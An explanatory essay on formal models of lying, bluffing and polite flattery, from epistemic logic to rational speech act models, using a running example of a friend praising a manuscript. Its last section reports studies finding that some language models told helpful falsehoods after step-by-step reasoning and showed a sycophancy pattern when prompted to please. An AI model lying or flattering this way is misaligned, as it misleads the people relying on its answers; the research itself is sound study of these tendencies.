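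Whether this is a flaw depends on whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, thought that it does. He checked several logical definitions against a list of philosophical conditions that included this intention. The first to satisfy them all was the "lie about truth" in the table, from *A logical account of lying* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010). He rejected Caminada's simpler definition, on which a liar just says something she knows to be untrue.

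Caminada's definition does count the indifferent Bea as a liar. Terkourafi supports this general approach, arguing that a definition covering both malicious and white lies has to be "locutionary", that is, about what the speaker says. But Caminada's definition requires the speaker to know that the statement is untrue, so it excludes anyone who says something they believe is false but that happens to be true.

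The indifferent Bea is doing what Isaac and Bridewell, whose work Sakama and colleagues discuss, call pandering. A speaker panders when she does not care whether her words are true, though she may know. Isaac and Bridewell treat pandering as a question of ulterior motives, which the logic of belief, intention and communication leaves aside.

### Putting a value on Ann's happiness

A later framework can represent Ann's pleasure directly. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, distinguish a speaker's honesty from her motive, which may be benevolent or maleficent, and from the outcome. Causal rules determine which events follow from what she says. Each event has a utility, and the framework is used to evaluate her decision under several moral theories. In their version of Sartre's *The Wall*, the prisoner lies twice to protect his comrade.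 The first lie, that the comrade is in Madrid, protects him, but the second, about the cemetery, leads to his death. The prisoner's motive is the same both times, but only the first lie is permissible under a theory based on actual consequences.

Modelling Ann's case requires changing only the events and numbers. Suppose praise pleases her (+1), criticism hurts her (−1), and a humiliating rejection from a publisher would hurt her more (−3). Bea must either praise or criticise the manuscript. She thinks Ann writes only for herself, but if Bea praises the manuscript, Ann will send it to a publisher, who will reject it.

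- By the consequences Bea expects, praise is worth +1 and criticism −1, so she may lie.
- By the actual consequences, praise is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and criticism −1, so she may not.
- Under an absolute duty of honesty, she may not lie whatever the numbers.
- If she may lie only to people who do not deserve the truth, such as murderers, she may not lie to Ann.
- If she may lie whenever she expects honesty to have worse consequences, she may.

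The vanity publisher now differs from Bea because he expects Ann to lose her money. But the framework doesn't model intentions to deceive or beliefs about other people's beliefs. It represents Ann's mind only as a record of which statements she would find credible. It also treats anything Bea does not believe as something she believes to be false, so it can't represent a bluff.

Economists classify kind lies by who gains from them. *White Lies* calls a lie altruistic if it helps the listener at the speaker's expense, and a Pareto white lie if it helps both. Bea's lie would be a Pareto white lie if she also wanted Ann's help with her own book. In the paper's experiments, a large fraction of participants were reluctant to tell even a Pareto white lie, though some would tell an altruistic one that cost them a little and helped the other person a lot. Many people seem to mind lying in itself.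 Icard and colleagues acknowledge that a lie could be bad in itself, but treat this as negligible compared with somebody's death. It might not be negligible when only a pleasant afternoon is at stake.

Bea might also have praised the manuscript sincerely after reading half of it, then changed her mind when she reached the ending. In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) prove that a duty to be honest when speaking never requires her to retract the praise. They therefore add a second duty, not to let a listener go on believing what the speaker no longer believes. In their example, a legal assistant tells a client that he has 30 days to appeal, then learns that the limit is 15. If only consequences matter, the assistant must correct the mistake only while the client can still meet the deadline, but the added duty requires a correction even afterwards. Bea breaks this duty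 if she keeps quiet about the ending, even though she never said anything insincere.

### Advice for dishonest speakers

Grice wrote maxims for cooperative speakers, and Sakama and colleagues wrote six for dishonest ones. Under the first three, an agent should lie, bluff and withhold information only as much as its objective requires. If "it's good" is enough, Bea should not add that it will win prizes. A bigger lie is easier to detect because it takes Ann's beliefs further from the truth, and it gives Bea more to keep up. Under the other three, an agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding information, withholding to bluffing, and bluffing to lying, whenever the preferred option would work. No maxim limits half-truths, because telling more of the truth leaves the listener knowing more.

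The ranking can also be used to judge how far to trust an agent. A lawyer might tell half-truths and withhold information for a client but refuse to bluff or lie. If agents follow the maxims, one caught telling a half-truth may still be trusted not to lie, whereas one caught lying might do anything in the ranking.

However, these maxims rank only what Bea does, regardless of what Ann ends up believing. If Ann concludes from the remark about reading in one sitting that her manuscript is good, she is just as wrong as if Bea had told her it was. It is also doubtful that Bea should prefer a bluff to a lie if bluffing involves lying about having an opinion.

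The list also has no maxim that Bea should use the plain truth if that would work. Sakama and colleagues informally describe a liar with an objective as someone who believes that the truth would not achieve it, but their formula has no clause for this. The omission matters for a speaker who wants to please, because Bea might cheer Ann up by sincerely telling her that the prose is clear. If Bea doesn't want Ann to conclude anything more from this, her remark is not even a half-truth.

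### Whether Ann is deceived

Deceiving Ann, unlike lying to her, requires an effect on her beliefs. Sakama and colleagues sketch this with a further symbol, ⇒, which means "has the consequence that". Bea deceives Ann by lying if

(C(*p*) ∧ B(Bea, ¬*p*) ∧ I(Bea, B(Ann, *p*))) ⇒ B(Ann, *p*).

They define deception by bluffing, withholding and half-truth in the same way. The deception can succeed without changing Ann's mind, because a lie that keeps her believing what she already believed also counts.

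The formula doesn't require *p* to be false. If Bea has terrible taste and the manuscript is excellent, her lie gives Ann a true belief, but under the formula she has still deceived Ann. This conflicts with the paper's description of deception as causing a false belief. Adding ¬*p* as a condition would fix the conflict.

A larger limitation is that the symbol ⇒ records only that a lie worked. Sakama and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not model how communication changes a hearer's beliefs, and that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit this better. Their logic therefore cannot predict what Ann will believe if she already thinks her manuscript is bad, or if she knows that Bea is kind.

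## What does a listener believe after a lie, according to dynamic epistemic logic?

To predict what Ann will believe, a logic needs a description of her beliefs before Bea speaks and a rule for changing it when she does. Dynamic epistemic logic has both. It describes beliefs with possible-world models, also known as Kripke models, which have three ingredients:

- worlds, each of which is one way things might be;
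- a record of which facts hold in each world;
- arrows for each person, which lead from a world to the worlds that she considers possible there.

A person believes whatever is true in every world that her arrows reach. If Ann's arrows reach one world where the manuscript is good and another where it is not, she is unsure whether it is good. If none of them reaches the actual world, she may believe something false. The arrows also represent beliefs about beliefs. Ann believes that Bea believes something if it is true in every world that can be reached by following one of Ann's arrows and then one of Bea's.

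### A lie in two worlds

In the actual world, w1, the manuscript is not good and Bea believes that it is not. In w2 it is good and Bea believes that it is. Ann can't tell which world she is in.

| | w1 (actual) | w2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the manuscript good? | No | Yes |
| Bea's arrows lead to | w1 | w2 |
| Ann's arrows lead to, before Bea speaks | w1 and w2 | w1 and w2 |
| Ann's arrows lead to, after "it's good" | w2 | w2 |

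Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of announcement by their preconditions: a truthful announcement requires B(Bea, *p*), a lie requires B(Bea, ¬*p*), and a bluff requires that neither holds.

He considered adding a requirement that Ann think *p* possible, or that Bea believe Ann does, for Bea's statement to count as a lie. He decided against it because we would still call Bea a liar if she didn't know whether Ann could believe her.

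The three announcements have different preconditions but the same effect. Bea keeps all her arrows. Ann loses every arrow to a world where Bea does not believe *p*, so she loses her arrows to w1 and keeps those to w2.

In w1, Ann now believes that the manuscript is good and that Bea thinks so too, while Bea still believes that it is not good. Bea's arrow from w1 leads back to w1, where Ann has just come to believe *p*, so Bea also believes that her lie has worked. Every arrow from w2 returns to w2, so Ann believes that she and Bea openly agree. She believes that Bea believes that Ann believes *p*, and so on without end.

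If w2 had been the actual world, the same words would have removed the same arrows, and Bea would have been truthful. If we added a world where Bea has never opened the manuscript and is bluffing, Ann would lose her arrow to that world too. The speaker knows whether she is being truthful, lying or bluffing, but the listener always takes her to be truthful.

An older version of the logic, which covers only truthful announcements, deletes worlds instead of arrows. This can't work for a lie, because it would delete the actual world. The older version also represents "Bea truthfully says *p*" as an announcement by an all-knowing outsider that Bea believes *p*. If the outsider announced this falsely in w1, Bea would lose her own arrow along with Ann's, which would make Bea's beliefs inconsistent. Van Ditmarsch therefore changes only the listener's arrows.

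Treating the speaker as an all-knowing outsider is still useful for simpler problems. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues left the speaker out of the model and counted a lie as successful if the listener believed it. Such a speaker can lie but cannot bluff, because bluffing requires being unsure whether what one says is true.

The two-world model assumes that Bea is a good judge. Suppose Ann also considers a world w3, in which the manuscript is bad but Bea sincerely likes it. When Bea says "it's good", Ann keeps her arrows to both w2 and w3, since Bea believes *p* in each. Ann is now convinced that Bea likes the manuscript, but still doesn't know whether it is good. She would conclude that it is good only if she also trusted Bea's judgement.

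### When Ann already likes her manuscript

Flatterers mostly tell people what they already believe. Suppose Ann is convinced that her manuscript is good but doesn't know whether Bea agrees. The actual world is still w1, but Ann's arrows lead only to w2, where the manuscript is good and Bea likes it, and to w4, where it is good but Bea doesn't like it.

When Bea says "it's good", Ann loses her arrows to w4. Ann already believed *p* and still does, so only her beliefs about Bea change. She now believes that Bea likes the manuscript, that Bea thinks they agree, and so on. If Bea's admiration is what pleases Ann, this change may be all that Bea wanted.

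If Bea says it again, nothing happens, because there are no more arrows to remove. If ten more friends praise the manuscript, Ann learns the opinions of ten more people, but her belief in *p* does not change. In practice, people who hear agreement from all sides tend to become surer of themselves, which is a large part of why flattery can do harm.

Van Ditmarsch acknowledges as a limitation that his agents "believe the lie completely, or not at all". He says that modelling growing confidence would need some mechanism of induction, in which repeated announcements, or announcements by different people, strengthen a belief.

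### Three kinds of listener

The rule for Ann's arrows makes her beliefs inconsistent if she already believes the opposite of what Bea says. If Ann is convinced that she is in w1, her only arrow leads there, and "it's good" removes it. A person believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible, so a person with no arrows believes every statement, because there is no world in which it could fail. Ann now believes both that her manuscript is good and that it is bad.

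*Dynamics of lying* distinguishes three ways in which a listener might respond to a lie. A credulous listener believes everything she hears, even if her beliefs become inconsistent. A sceptical listener accepts only what is consistent with her current beliefs. A belief-revising listener accepts everything but gives up old beliefs when they conflict with what she hears.

The table shows how each would respond to "it's good", assuming that Ann doesn't imagine Bea sincerely liking a bad manuscript.

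| Ann's beliefs beforehand | Credulous Ann | Sceptical Ann | Revising Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure whether it is good | Believes it is good | Believes it is good | Believes it is good |
| It is good; unsure what Bea thinks | Adds that Bea agrees | Adds that Bea agrees | Adds that Bea agrees |
| It is not good | Inconsistent | Still believes it is not good | Now believes it is good |
| It is good, but Bea thinks it is not | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Now believes that Bea agrees |

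Van Ditmarsch finds credulous listeners in the film *The Invention of Lying*, whose hero is the only person able to lie. He states a fact, then its opposite, then the fact again, and his friends believe him every time. He also tells them, while gesturing with both arms, that he has only one.

Sceptical listeners are more realistic, but it is less clear what they conclude about the speaker. Van Ditmarsch first says that a charitable sceptic assumes the speaker is honestly mistaken. But when he explains the formal definition, he says that a listener who already believed the opposite is indifferent between a truthful announcement, a bluff and a lie. When Ann is sceptical, Bea can't always tell whether Ann believed her.

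The last row of the table shows another problem with the sceptic. She checks whether *p* is consistent with her beliefs, but not whether Bea's sincerity is. Suppose Ann, a sceptic, thinks that her manuscript is good but is sure that Bea hated it. She has no objection to *p*, so she accepts the compliment as truthful. This removes her arrows to every world in which Bea dislikes the manuscript. She had no other arrows, so she now believes everything, including contradictions. People often agree with a compliment while doubting that the speaker means it, but a sceptic can't do so under this definition.

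### Ranking the worlds

Representing the listener who revises her beliefs requires a richer model, in which she ranks worlds by how plausible they are. She believes what is true in the most plausible worlds and knows only what is true in all the worlds she has not ruled out.

In van Ditmarsch's model, the listener also ranks the kinds of announcement, with a truthful one most plausible, a bluff less so and a lie least. He says this is about as charitable as a listener can be. After an announcement, she re-ranks the worlds by the kind of announcement it would have been in each, and uses her old ranking only to break ties.

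Suppose Ann believes that her manuscript is bad, so she ranks w1, where it is bad, above w2, where it is good. Bea says "it's good". That would be a lie in w1 but truthful in w2, so Ann moves w2 to the top and comes to believe the manuscript is good. If Bea then took it back, w1 would return to the top. The re-ranking works however firmly Ann held her old belief, as long as she had not ruled out w2 altogether.

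This listener can at least recognize a lie. If Ann knows that Bea dislikes the manuscript, she has already ruled out the worlds where Bea likes it, so the praise is a lie in every world that remains. Ann concludes that Bea lied, and Ann's beliefs remain consistent.

A ranking can also represent one belief as firmer than another, meaning it would take more to dislodge. Here, though, repeating a compliment does not make the listener more confident. Bea's first compliment moves the worlds where she believes *p* ahead of the rest, and repeating it leaves the ranking unchanged because they are already there.

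Probabilities represent belief better here because they can rise gradually. Suppose Ann's credence in *p* is already 0.75. With the figures from the first section, praise from the frank Bea raises it to about 0.96, and praise from the kind Bea raises it to about 0.84 if Ann allows for her kindness. Praise from other friends who judged the manuscript independently would raise it further. The all-or-nothing logic would not show these increases, because Ann would already believe *p* before hearing any praise.

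### Lying about what one knows

Van Ditmarsch's longest example is about lies concerning the speaker's own knowledge. It uses an old riddle about consecutive numbers, here with Ann and Bea in place of the original players. Someone whispers a whole number, 0 or greater, to each of them. Both know that the numbers differ by one. Ann hears 2 and Bea hears 3.

If both are truthful, they can work out each other's numbers just by saying whether they know them:

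1. Ann says that she doesn't know Bea's number. So Ann can't have 0, because she would then know that Bea had 1.
2. Bea says that she doesn't know Ann's number. So Bea can't have 1, because she would then have been choosing between 0 and 2, and Ann has just ruled out 0.
3. Ann had been choosing between 1 and 3, so she now says that she knows Bea's number.
4. Bea had been choosing between 2 and 4. With 4, Ann would still be unsure whether Bea had 3 or 5. So Ann has 2, and Bea says that she knows it.

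Now suppose Ann opens by falsely claiming that she knows Bea's number. Her claim could be true only if she had 0. Bea has 3 and knows that Ann has 2 or 4, so she doesn't believe it. But the lie could have worked as far as Ann knew, because she thought Bea might have 1. In that case, Bea would have believed her and wrongly concluded that Ann had 0.

A credulous Bea ends up with inconsistent beliefs. A sceptical Bea keeps her beliefs about the numbers, but the lie can also give her a reason to think that Ann has 2, because if Ann had 4, she would have known that Bea could not believe her. Van Ditmarsch offers this only as informal reasoning.

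In another version, Ann truthfully says that she doesn't know Bea's number, and Bea then lies by claiming to know Ann's. Ann thinks that Bea has 1 or 3. If Bea had 1, she really would know Ann's number by now, so Ann believes her and concludes that Bea has 1. Ann then announces that she knows Bea's number, which is an honest mistake. If Ann had 4, she could not have believed Bea's claim and would not have made this announcement. Bea therefore works out that Ann has 2, and so now knows the number she had lied about knowing.

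Because both players know the rules, they can distinguish lies from mistakes. When Ann opens with her lie, Bea can be certain that Ann is lying, since nobody with 2 or 4 could honestly think that she knew. An author whose friend has praised her manuscript has no such rules, and she might be wrong about the manuscript or about what her friend thinks of it. Van Ditmarsch points out that a listener who has only beliefs, and no knowledge, cannot reliably tell a lie from a mistake.

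Lies about beliefs also make lying harder to distinguish from bluffing, since a bluffer who says "I believe it's good" is lying about her own opinion. Van Ditmarsch would rather call this a bluff too, because he takes announcing "I believe *p*" to amount to announcing *p*. He proves that any announcement has an equivalent form without the superfluous reference to the speaker's own belief.

Van Ditmarsch gives his most polite example of a lie in a footnote. Suppose a colleague is getting divorced. You know it, and I know that you know it, but we have never discussed it. I could say "You know that she is getting divorced", but you might not want to admit that you do. So, out of tact, I say "You may not know that she is getting divorced", which I believe to be false. Van Ditmarsch wonders whether lies about facts seem worse than lies about what people know, and whether a lie becomes more innocent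 the more layers of belief it contains.

### Lies that come true

The claim to know Ann's number was false when Bea made it and true soon afterwards. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies statements that become true when announced. Its model leaves out the speaker, so a "lie" is any false announcement, whatever the speaker believed. A statement can be true or false before the announcement and true or false after it, which gives four possibilities.

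| Before | After | Their name for it | A statement that always behaves this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | True lie | "It's good, or you think it is" |
| False | False | Impossible lie | "It's good" |
| True | True | Successful | "It's good" |
| True | False | Self-refuting | "It's good, and you don't believe it is" |

"It's good" appears twice because an announcement cannot change a plain fact. Bea can praise a bad manuscript all day without making it good.

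In the first row's true lie, Bea tells Ann about the manuscript, "it's good, or you think it is." This is false when Bea says it, because the manuscript is bad and Ann has no opinion about it. But Ann knows that she doesn't think it's good, so if she believes Bea, she concludes that it is. Bea's sentence is then true, because Ann now thinks the manuscript is good.

A flatterer would be more likely to say "You really believe in this book", hoping that Ann will start to. In the logic, this can succeed only in a useless way. Ann knows her own mind, so if she does not believe in the book, she knows that Bea is wrong. If Ann is credulous, she loses all her arrows and comes to believe in the book only because she now believes every statement. Ågotnes and colleagues find such cases uninteresting and concentrate on true lies that the listener could believe. Real authors are often less certain of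 what they think, so the remark might well work on them.

Repeating a plain compliment has no further effect, but some statements about beliefs switch between true and false as someone keeps announcing them. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that for any infinite sequence of "true" and "false", there is a statement and a model, with agents whose beliefs are consistent at the start, such that the statement's truth value follows that sequence when it is announced repeatedly.

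Everyday lies more often come true because people act on them. In another of the paper's examples, two friends hesitating about a party each hear, falsely, that the other is going, so both change their minds and go. To represent this, Ågotnes and colleagues combine private announcements with a separate operation that changes the facts. Bea's praise could come true in the same way if it encouraged Ann to rewrite the ending and this made the manuscript good.

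What Bea said might not matter much, though. The paper begins with the legend of the Chinese general Sun Bin, who carved "Pang Juan dies under this tree" on a tree where his troops lay in ambush. His enemy Pang Juan gave away his position by lighting a torch to read it, and died there. He would also have died if the carving had said that the moon was made of green cheese. Similarly, if any friendly remark would have sent Ann back to her desk, the content of Bea's compliment had little to do with its coming true.

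### Motive and suspicion

Van Ditmarsch leaves out the speaker's intentions, but adding them would not change what Ann believes, because truthful announcements, bluffs and lies all change her arrows in the same way. So Ann ends up with the same beliefs whether she hears the kind friend or the vanity publisher.

The models also represent the speaker only weakly. Van Ditmarsch concedes that they cannot distinguish Bea truthfully saying *p* from an outsider announcing that Bea believes *p*. The difference matters for flattery, because Ann has more reason to believe that Bea likes her manuscript if she hears it from a third person than if Bea tells her directly. In the first case, Bea may not have been trying to please her.

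The listeners can detect a lie, as in the riddle, but they do not become warier afterwards. Van Ditmarsch suggests adding a history of lies that agents could use to decide how to communicate, and studying games in which a player incurs a heavy penalty if another player detects her lie.

In van Ditmarsch and colleagues' analysis of Liar's Dice, where lying is part of the game, the players never believe what anyone says. Ann would be right to listen this way in a writers' group whose members praise everything, but with most friends she would lose the information in their sincere compliments. She would do better to decide how much to believe Bea based on how much Bea wants to please her, which requires a model that represents Bea's kindness as a number.

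## How can a model weigh kindness against truth?

Cognitive scientists who study politeness have built a model that weighs kindness against truth, using the rational speech act framework that Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. In this framework, a speaker tends to choose the words that best serve her goals, given how she expects the listener to interpret them.

This threatens to go round in circles. Ann interprets Bea's words by asking why Bea chose them, but Bea chose them by predicting how Ann would interpret them. As *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) explains, the framework avoids an endless regress by starting from an imaginary listener who takes everything at face value. It has three participants:

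- The literal listener updates her credences according to the ordinary meaning of the words.
- The speaker gives each possible message a score, called its utility, based on what it would do to the literal listener. She usually sends a message with a high score.
- The pragmatic listener knows how the speaker chooses, and uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the words to the facts.

In our terms, the literal listener is a naive Ann and the pragmatic listener is an informed Ann. A number we will call Bea's choice sharpness determines how strictly she follows the scores. At 0 she picks a message at random, and the higher it is, the closer she comes to always choosing the message with the highest utility.

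In the basic version, the speaker only wants to inform. *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) gives her a second goal, kindness. A message is kind to the extent that the listener would value the state of affairs it leads her to believe in. This definition captures the fact that *believing* her manuscript is good is what pleases Ann, which the logic of Sakama and colleagues could not easily represent. But a kind speaker always wants her compliment to be believed, so the model can't represent a Bea who enjoys saying something nice and doesn't care whether Ann believes it.

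### Bea's choice in numbers

Suppose the literal Ann gives a credence of 0.9 to whatever Bea tells her. A good manuscript is worth 1 to Ann and a bad one 0. Bea knows which it is, and gives truth a weight of 0.2 and kindness a weight of 0.8. The utility of a message is then

0.2 × ln(Ann's credence in the truth) + 0.8 × (Ann's credence that the manuscript is good).

The natural logarithm (ln) of Ann's credence in the truth is 0 if she is certain of it and drops steeply as her credence approaches 0. Leaving Ann badly misled is therefore much worse for Bea than leaving Ann slightly unsure.

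| The manuscript is | Bea says | Truth | Kindness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | "It's good" | 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.46 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Bad | "It's not good" | 0.2 × ln 0.9 = −0.02 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Good | "It's good" | 0.2 × ln 0.9 = −0.02 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Good | "It's not good" | 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.46 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | −0.38 |

The odds that Bea praises the manuscript are e raised to the power of her choice sharpness times the difference between the two utilities. In this example, her sharpness is 3. If the manuscript is bad, praise has the higher utility by 0.20, so the odds are e^0.60, or about 1.8 to 1, and she calls it good about 65% of the time. If it is good, praise has the higher utility by 1.08, so the odds are about 25 to 1, and she calls it good about 96% of the time.

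In the first section we assumed that kind Bea praised half of the work she disliked. Here we can derive that figure from her weights, but only if we first fix the scale on which Ann values her manuscript. If a good manuscript were worth 2 to Ann, the same weights would make Bea praise a bad one about 93% of the time. So a weight of 0.8 on kindness may not mean the same thing in two different experiments.

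### What Ann learns from praise and criticism

Now suppose Ann is informed and starts with even odds that her manuscript is good. If Bea praises it, the likelihood ratio is 0.96/0.65, or about 1.5, so Ann's credence that it is good rises only to about 0.60. If Bea criticises it, the ratio is 0.038/0.354, or about 1 to 9, and her credence that it is bad rises to about 0.90.

As in the first section, praise has lost most of its information but criticism has not. Kindness pushes Bea to praise any manuscript, so when she criticises one, her concern for the truth has probably outweighed her kindness. However, Bea criticises only 35% of bad manuscripts, so Ann doesn't often get this information.

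The result also depends on Bea caring somewhat about the truth. The table shows the same calculation with other weights, assuming in each case that Ann knows them.

| Bea's weight on truth | Praises a bad manuscript | Praises a good manuscript | Ann's credence that it is good, after praise | Ann's credence that it is bad, after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 94% | 0.54 | 0.76 |
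| 0.2 | 65% | 96% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 1% | Over 99% | 0.99 | Over 0.99 |

If Bea gives truth no weight, she still criticises 8% of manuscripts because her choices are imprecise, but she criticises good and bad ones at the same rate, so neither her criticism nor her praise is evidence of a manuscript's quality. Once her weight on truth reaches 0.2, her criticism is strong evidence that a manuscript is bad, whatever the exact weight, but the strength of her praise as evidence still varies enormously with that weight.

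Ann can draw the wrong conclusion if she misjudges how much weight Bea gives to truth. Suppose that weight is 0.2 but Ann thinks it is 0.8. When Bea praises the manuscript, Ann reasons correctly from this false premise, and her credence that the manuscript is good rises to 0.99. Taking the praise at face value would have given 0.9, which is closer to the 0.60 she would have reached if she had known Bea's weights. If Bea criticises the manuscript, Ann's credence that it is bad rises to a little above 0.99 when it should be 0.90, which is a much smaller error.

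Ann can also underestimate how much Bea values truth. If Bea's weight on truth is 0.5 and Ann thinks it is 0.1, Bea's praise leaves Ann at 0.54 instead of 0.90, so a sincere compliment loses most of its effect.

Ann will usually be unsure how much weight Bea puts on truth. Suppose she thinks weights of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. Averaged over the two kinds of speaker, the probability of praise is about 0.98 if the manuscript is good and 0.33 if it is bad. After praise, Ann therefore gives a probability of about 0.75 that the manuscript is good. After criticism, she gives a probability of 0.97 that it is bad. Her probability that Bea is the kinder sort, with a weight of 0.2, also changes, rising from 0.5 to 0.62 after praise and falling to 0.28 after criticism.

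In Yoon and colleagues' model, the listener infers the facts and the speaker's weights together. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) notes that each can help to reveal the other. Ann can use Bea's words to infer how kind Bea is if she knows what the manuscript is like, or to infer what the manuscript is like if she knows how kind Bea is. If she knows neither, she depends on her prior assumptions about people like Bea, which might not hold in another culture. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) tests the hypothesis that people from different cultures weigh politeness and informativeness differently, and so interpret the same words differently.

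### People discount praise from a nice speaker

The 2016 paper tested the listener's half of the model. Thirty-five people read short stories in which someone had, for instance, baked a cake and asked a friend about it. Each story gave the friend's answer (from "terrible" to "amazing") and the friend's goal (to be honest, nice or mean). Participants then guessed the friend's real opinion on a scale of one to five hearts.

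When the friend was trying to be nice, participants took praise to mean noticeably less than they did from an honest friend, and the gap widened as the praise grew stronger. But "it was bad" meant the same from either friend. The worked example shows the same asymmetry, although Yoon and colleagues mention a more mundane explanation for the result, that a bad rating leaves little room to go lower. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in the average guesses.

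Participants discounted *criticism* when the friend was trying to be mean. So listeners discount whatever the speaker's motive would have led her to say anyway, and the asymmetry doesn't come from anything special about bad news. Participants took praise from a mean friend as sarcasm, which the model failed to capture.

In another experiment, 45 people saw the friend's words and real opinion, and rated how likely it was that the friend was trying to be honest, nice or mean. The model accounted for 82% of the variation in their ratings. These experiments cover both halves of the double inference, but each told participants one half and asked them to infer the other. Ann's task is harder than any participant's because she knows neither Bea's opinion nor her motive.

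### Wanting to look kind and honest

Suppose Bea realises that Ann discounts her praise, so that praise both pleases and misleads Ann less. If we redo the calculation with the informed Ann's credences instead of the literal Ann's, Bea becomes slightly less honest and praises a bad manuscript about 67% of the time.

A speaker who thinks this far ahead can also care about what the listener concludes about *her*. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) added this as a third goal in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*. Their speaker wants to project a particular mixture of informativeness and kindness, given by a number φ, where 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind. The self-presentational utility of a message is the log of the pragmatic listener's credence that the speaker has that mixture of goals. The total utility is a weighted sum of truth, kindness and self-presentation,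 minus a small penalty for longer messages.

The image a speaker wants to project changes what she says. If she wants to look kind, she gushes, but if she wants to look honest, she says harsh things that kindness could not explain and is more negative than a speaker who is just trying to inform. A listener should therefore also discount criticism from a friend who likes to seem discerning. A speaker who wants to look both kind and honest says things like "it wasn't terrible".

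Each of the experiment's 202 participants read 12 scenarios in which a performer asked an expert for an opinion. The scenarios covered every combination of the expert's true opinion (zero to three hearts) and goal (to be informative, to make the performer feel good, or both). Participants chose what the expert would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance.

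As predicted, people with both goals used more negation about bad performances than people with either goal alone. They neither told the blunt truth nor lied outright, or at least not obviously. A speaker who says "it wasn't terrible" about a poem she thinks deserves no hearts is literally asserting something she believes to be false. But an informed listener suspects politeness and lowers her estimate of the poem, so the insincere assertion may deceive nobody.

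The best-fitting weights for each instruction were:

| Instruction | Truth | Kindness | Self-presentation | Image projected (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Be kind | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Be both | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Even people told only to be kind gave some weight to truth. Self-presentation had the largest weight in every row, although it was not part of anyone's instructions.

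The full model explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% for a version without self-presentation and 96% for a version without kindness. Yoon and colleagues caution that these percentages are inflated because almost nobody chose many of the options. They relied instead on a comparison that penalises extra flexibility, in which the full model explained the data at least 50,000 times better than its nearest rival, the version without kindness. Only the full model predicted a strong preference for "not terrible" and "not bad" about a worthless performance. Still, the version without kindness came close enough to suggest that much of the apparent kindness in this task is a wish to look kind.

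Real speakers have far more than eight options. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same scenarios to people and language models and let them answer in their own words. Of 1,248 replies, 527 described the performance with an adjective, as the earlier experiment had required, and only 35 of those used negation. The model's most distinctive prediction is therefore about a form people rarely use when they can say anything they like, and Bea would be more likely to mention the clear prose.

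*Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research finding that a Bayesian extension of the framework best explains how people discount motivated advice. But it also cites a finding that listeners do not guard against a speaker who exploits their reasoning about her, as a speaker with an image to project does.

### Fitting the weights to language models

Researchers can fit these models to chatbots because the models need only a record of what a speaker said in each situation. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) does this with a related model. The speaker scores 1 for honesty if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and scores higher for helpfulness the more the statement improves the listener's choices. A number λ sets the relative weight of the two scores, from 0 for pure honesty to 1 for pure helpfulness.

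Helpfulness in this sense differs from kindness. Telling Ann that her mediocre manuscript is dreadful, so that she won't pay a vanity publisher to print it, would be dishonest and helpful but not kind.

The language models played a tour guide who advises tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its pattern. The guide could say that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1, which is false but steers the tourist towards a tasty mushroom. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering strongly raised the fitted λ in four of the seven, for example from 0.50 to 0.85 in Mixtral Instruct and from 0.68 to 0.90 in Llama 2 Chat. Most told more falsehoods after reasoning, and far more of those falsehoods were helpful. A speaker with a positive λ doesn't necessarily lie, however. GPT-4's λ was about a third, but it always told the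 truth in this experiment because it could usually find something both true and helpful to say.

Liu and colleagues then made the models choose between endorsing a given statement and staying silent, so that honesty and helpfulness conflicted. Two models favoured helpfulness before they were trained on human preferences and were more balanced afterwards. With step-by-step reasoning and a neutral prompt, GPT-4 Turbo would not endorse falsehoods, however helpful, but it endorsed some when prompted to be helpful. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

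The polite-speech task is closer to flattery. Zhao and Hawkins gave the original multiple-choice version to 11 language models. GPT-4o's choices matched people's best, with a correlation of 0.75, while the smallest models' choices had almost no correlation with people's. The language models mostly settled on one option where people spread their answers over several. They also sometimes softened criticism when told only to be informative. In the free-response version, human judges preferred the language models' replies to people's in 66% of trials, most strongly when the goal was to be informative.

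In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues fitted the full 2020 model, with all three goals, to systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When the prompt gave no goal, systems that reasoned before answering projected a more informative image than those that didn't, by about 0.2 on the scale of φ. In Liu's experiments, reasoning had made several models less honest. The two results are compatible because the tour guide's falsehoods helped the tourist choose a mushroom and had nothing to do with anyone's feelings.

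Instructions affected the language models much more than they had affected people. Murthy and colleagues had guessed that sycophancy would appear as heavy weight on looking kind and little weight on either telling the truth or actually making the listener feel good. All three model families showed this pattern when the prompt asked for an assistant that wanted to make someone feel good. People given a similar instruction had kept substantial weight on actually making the listener feel good.

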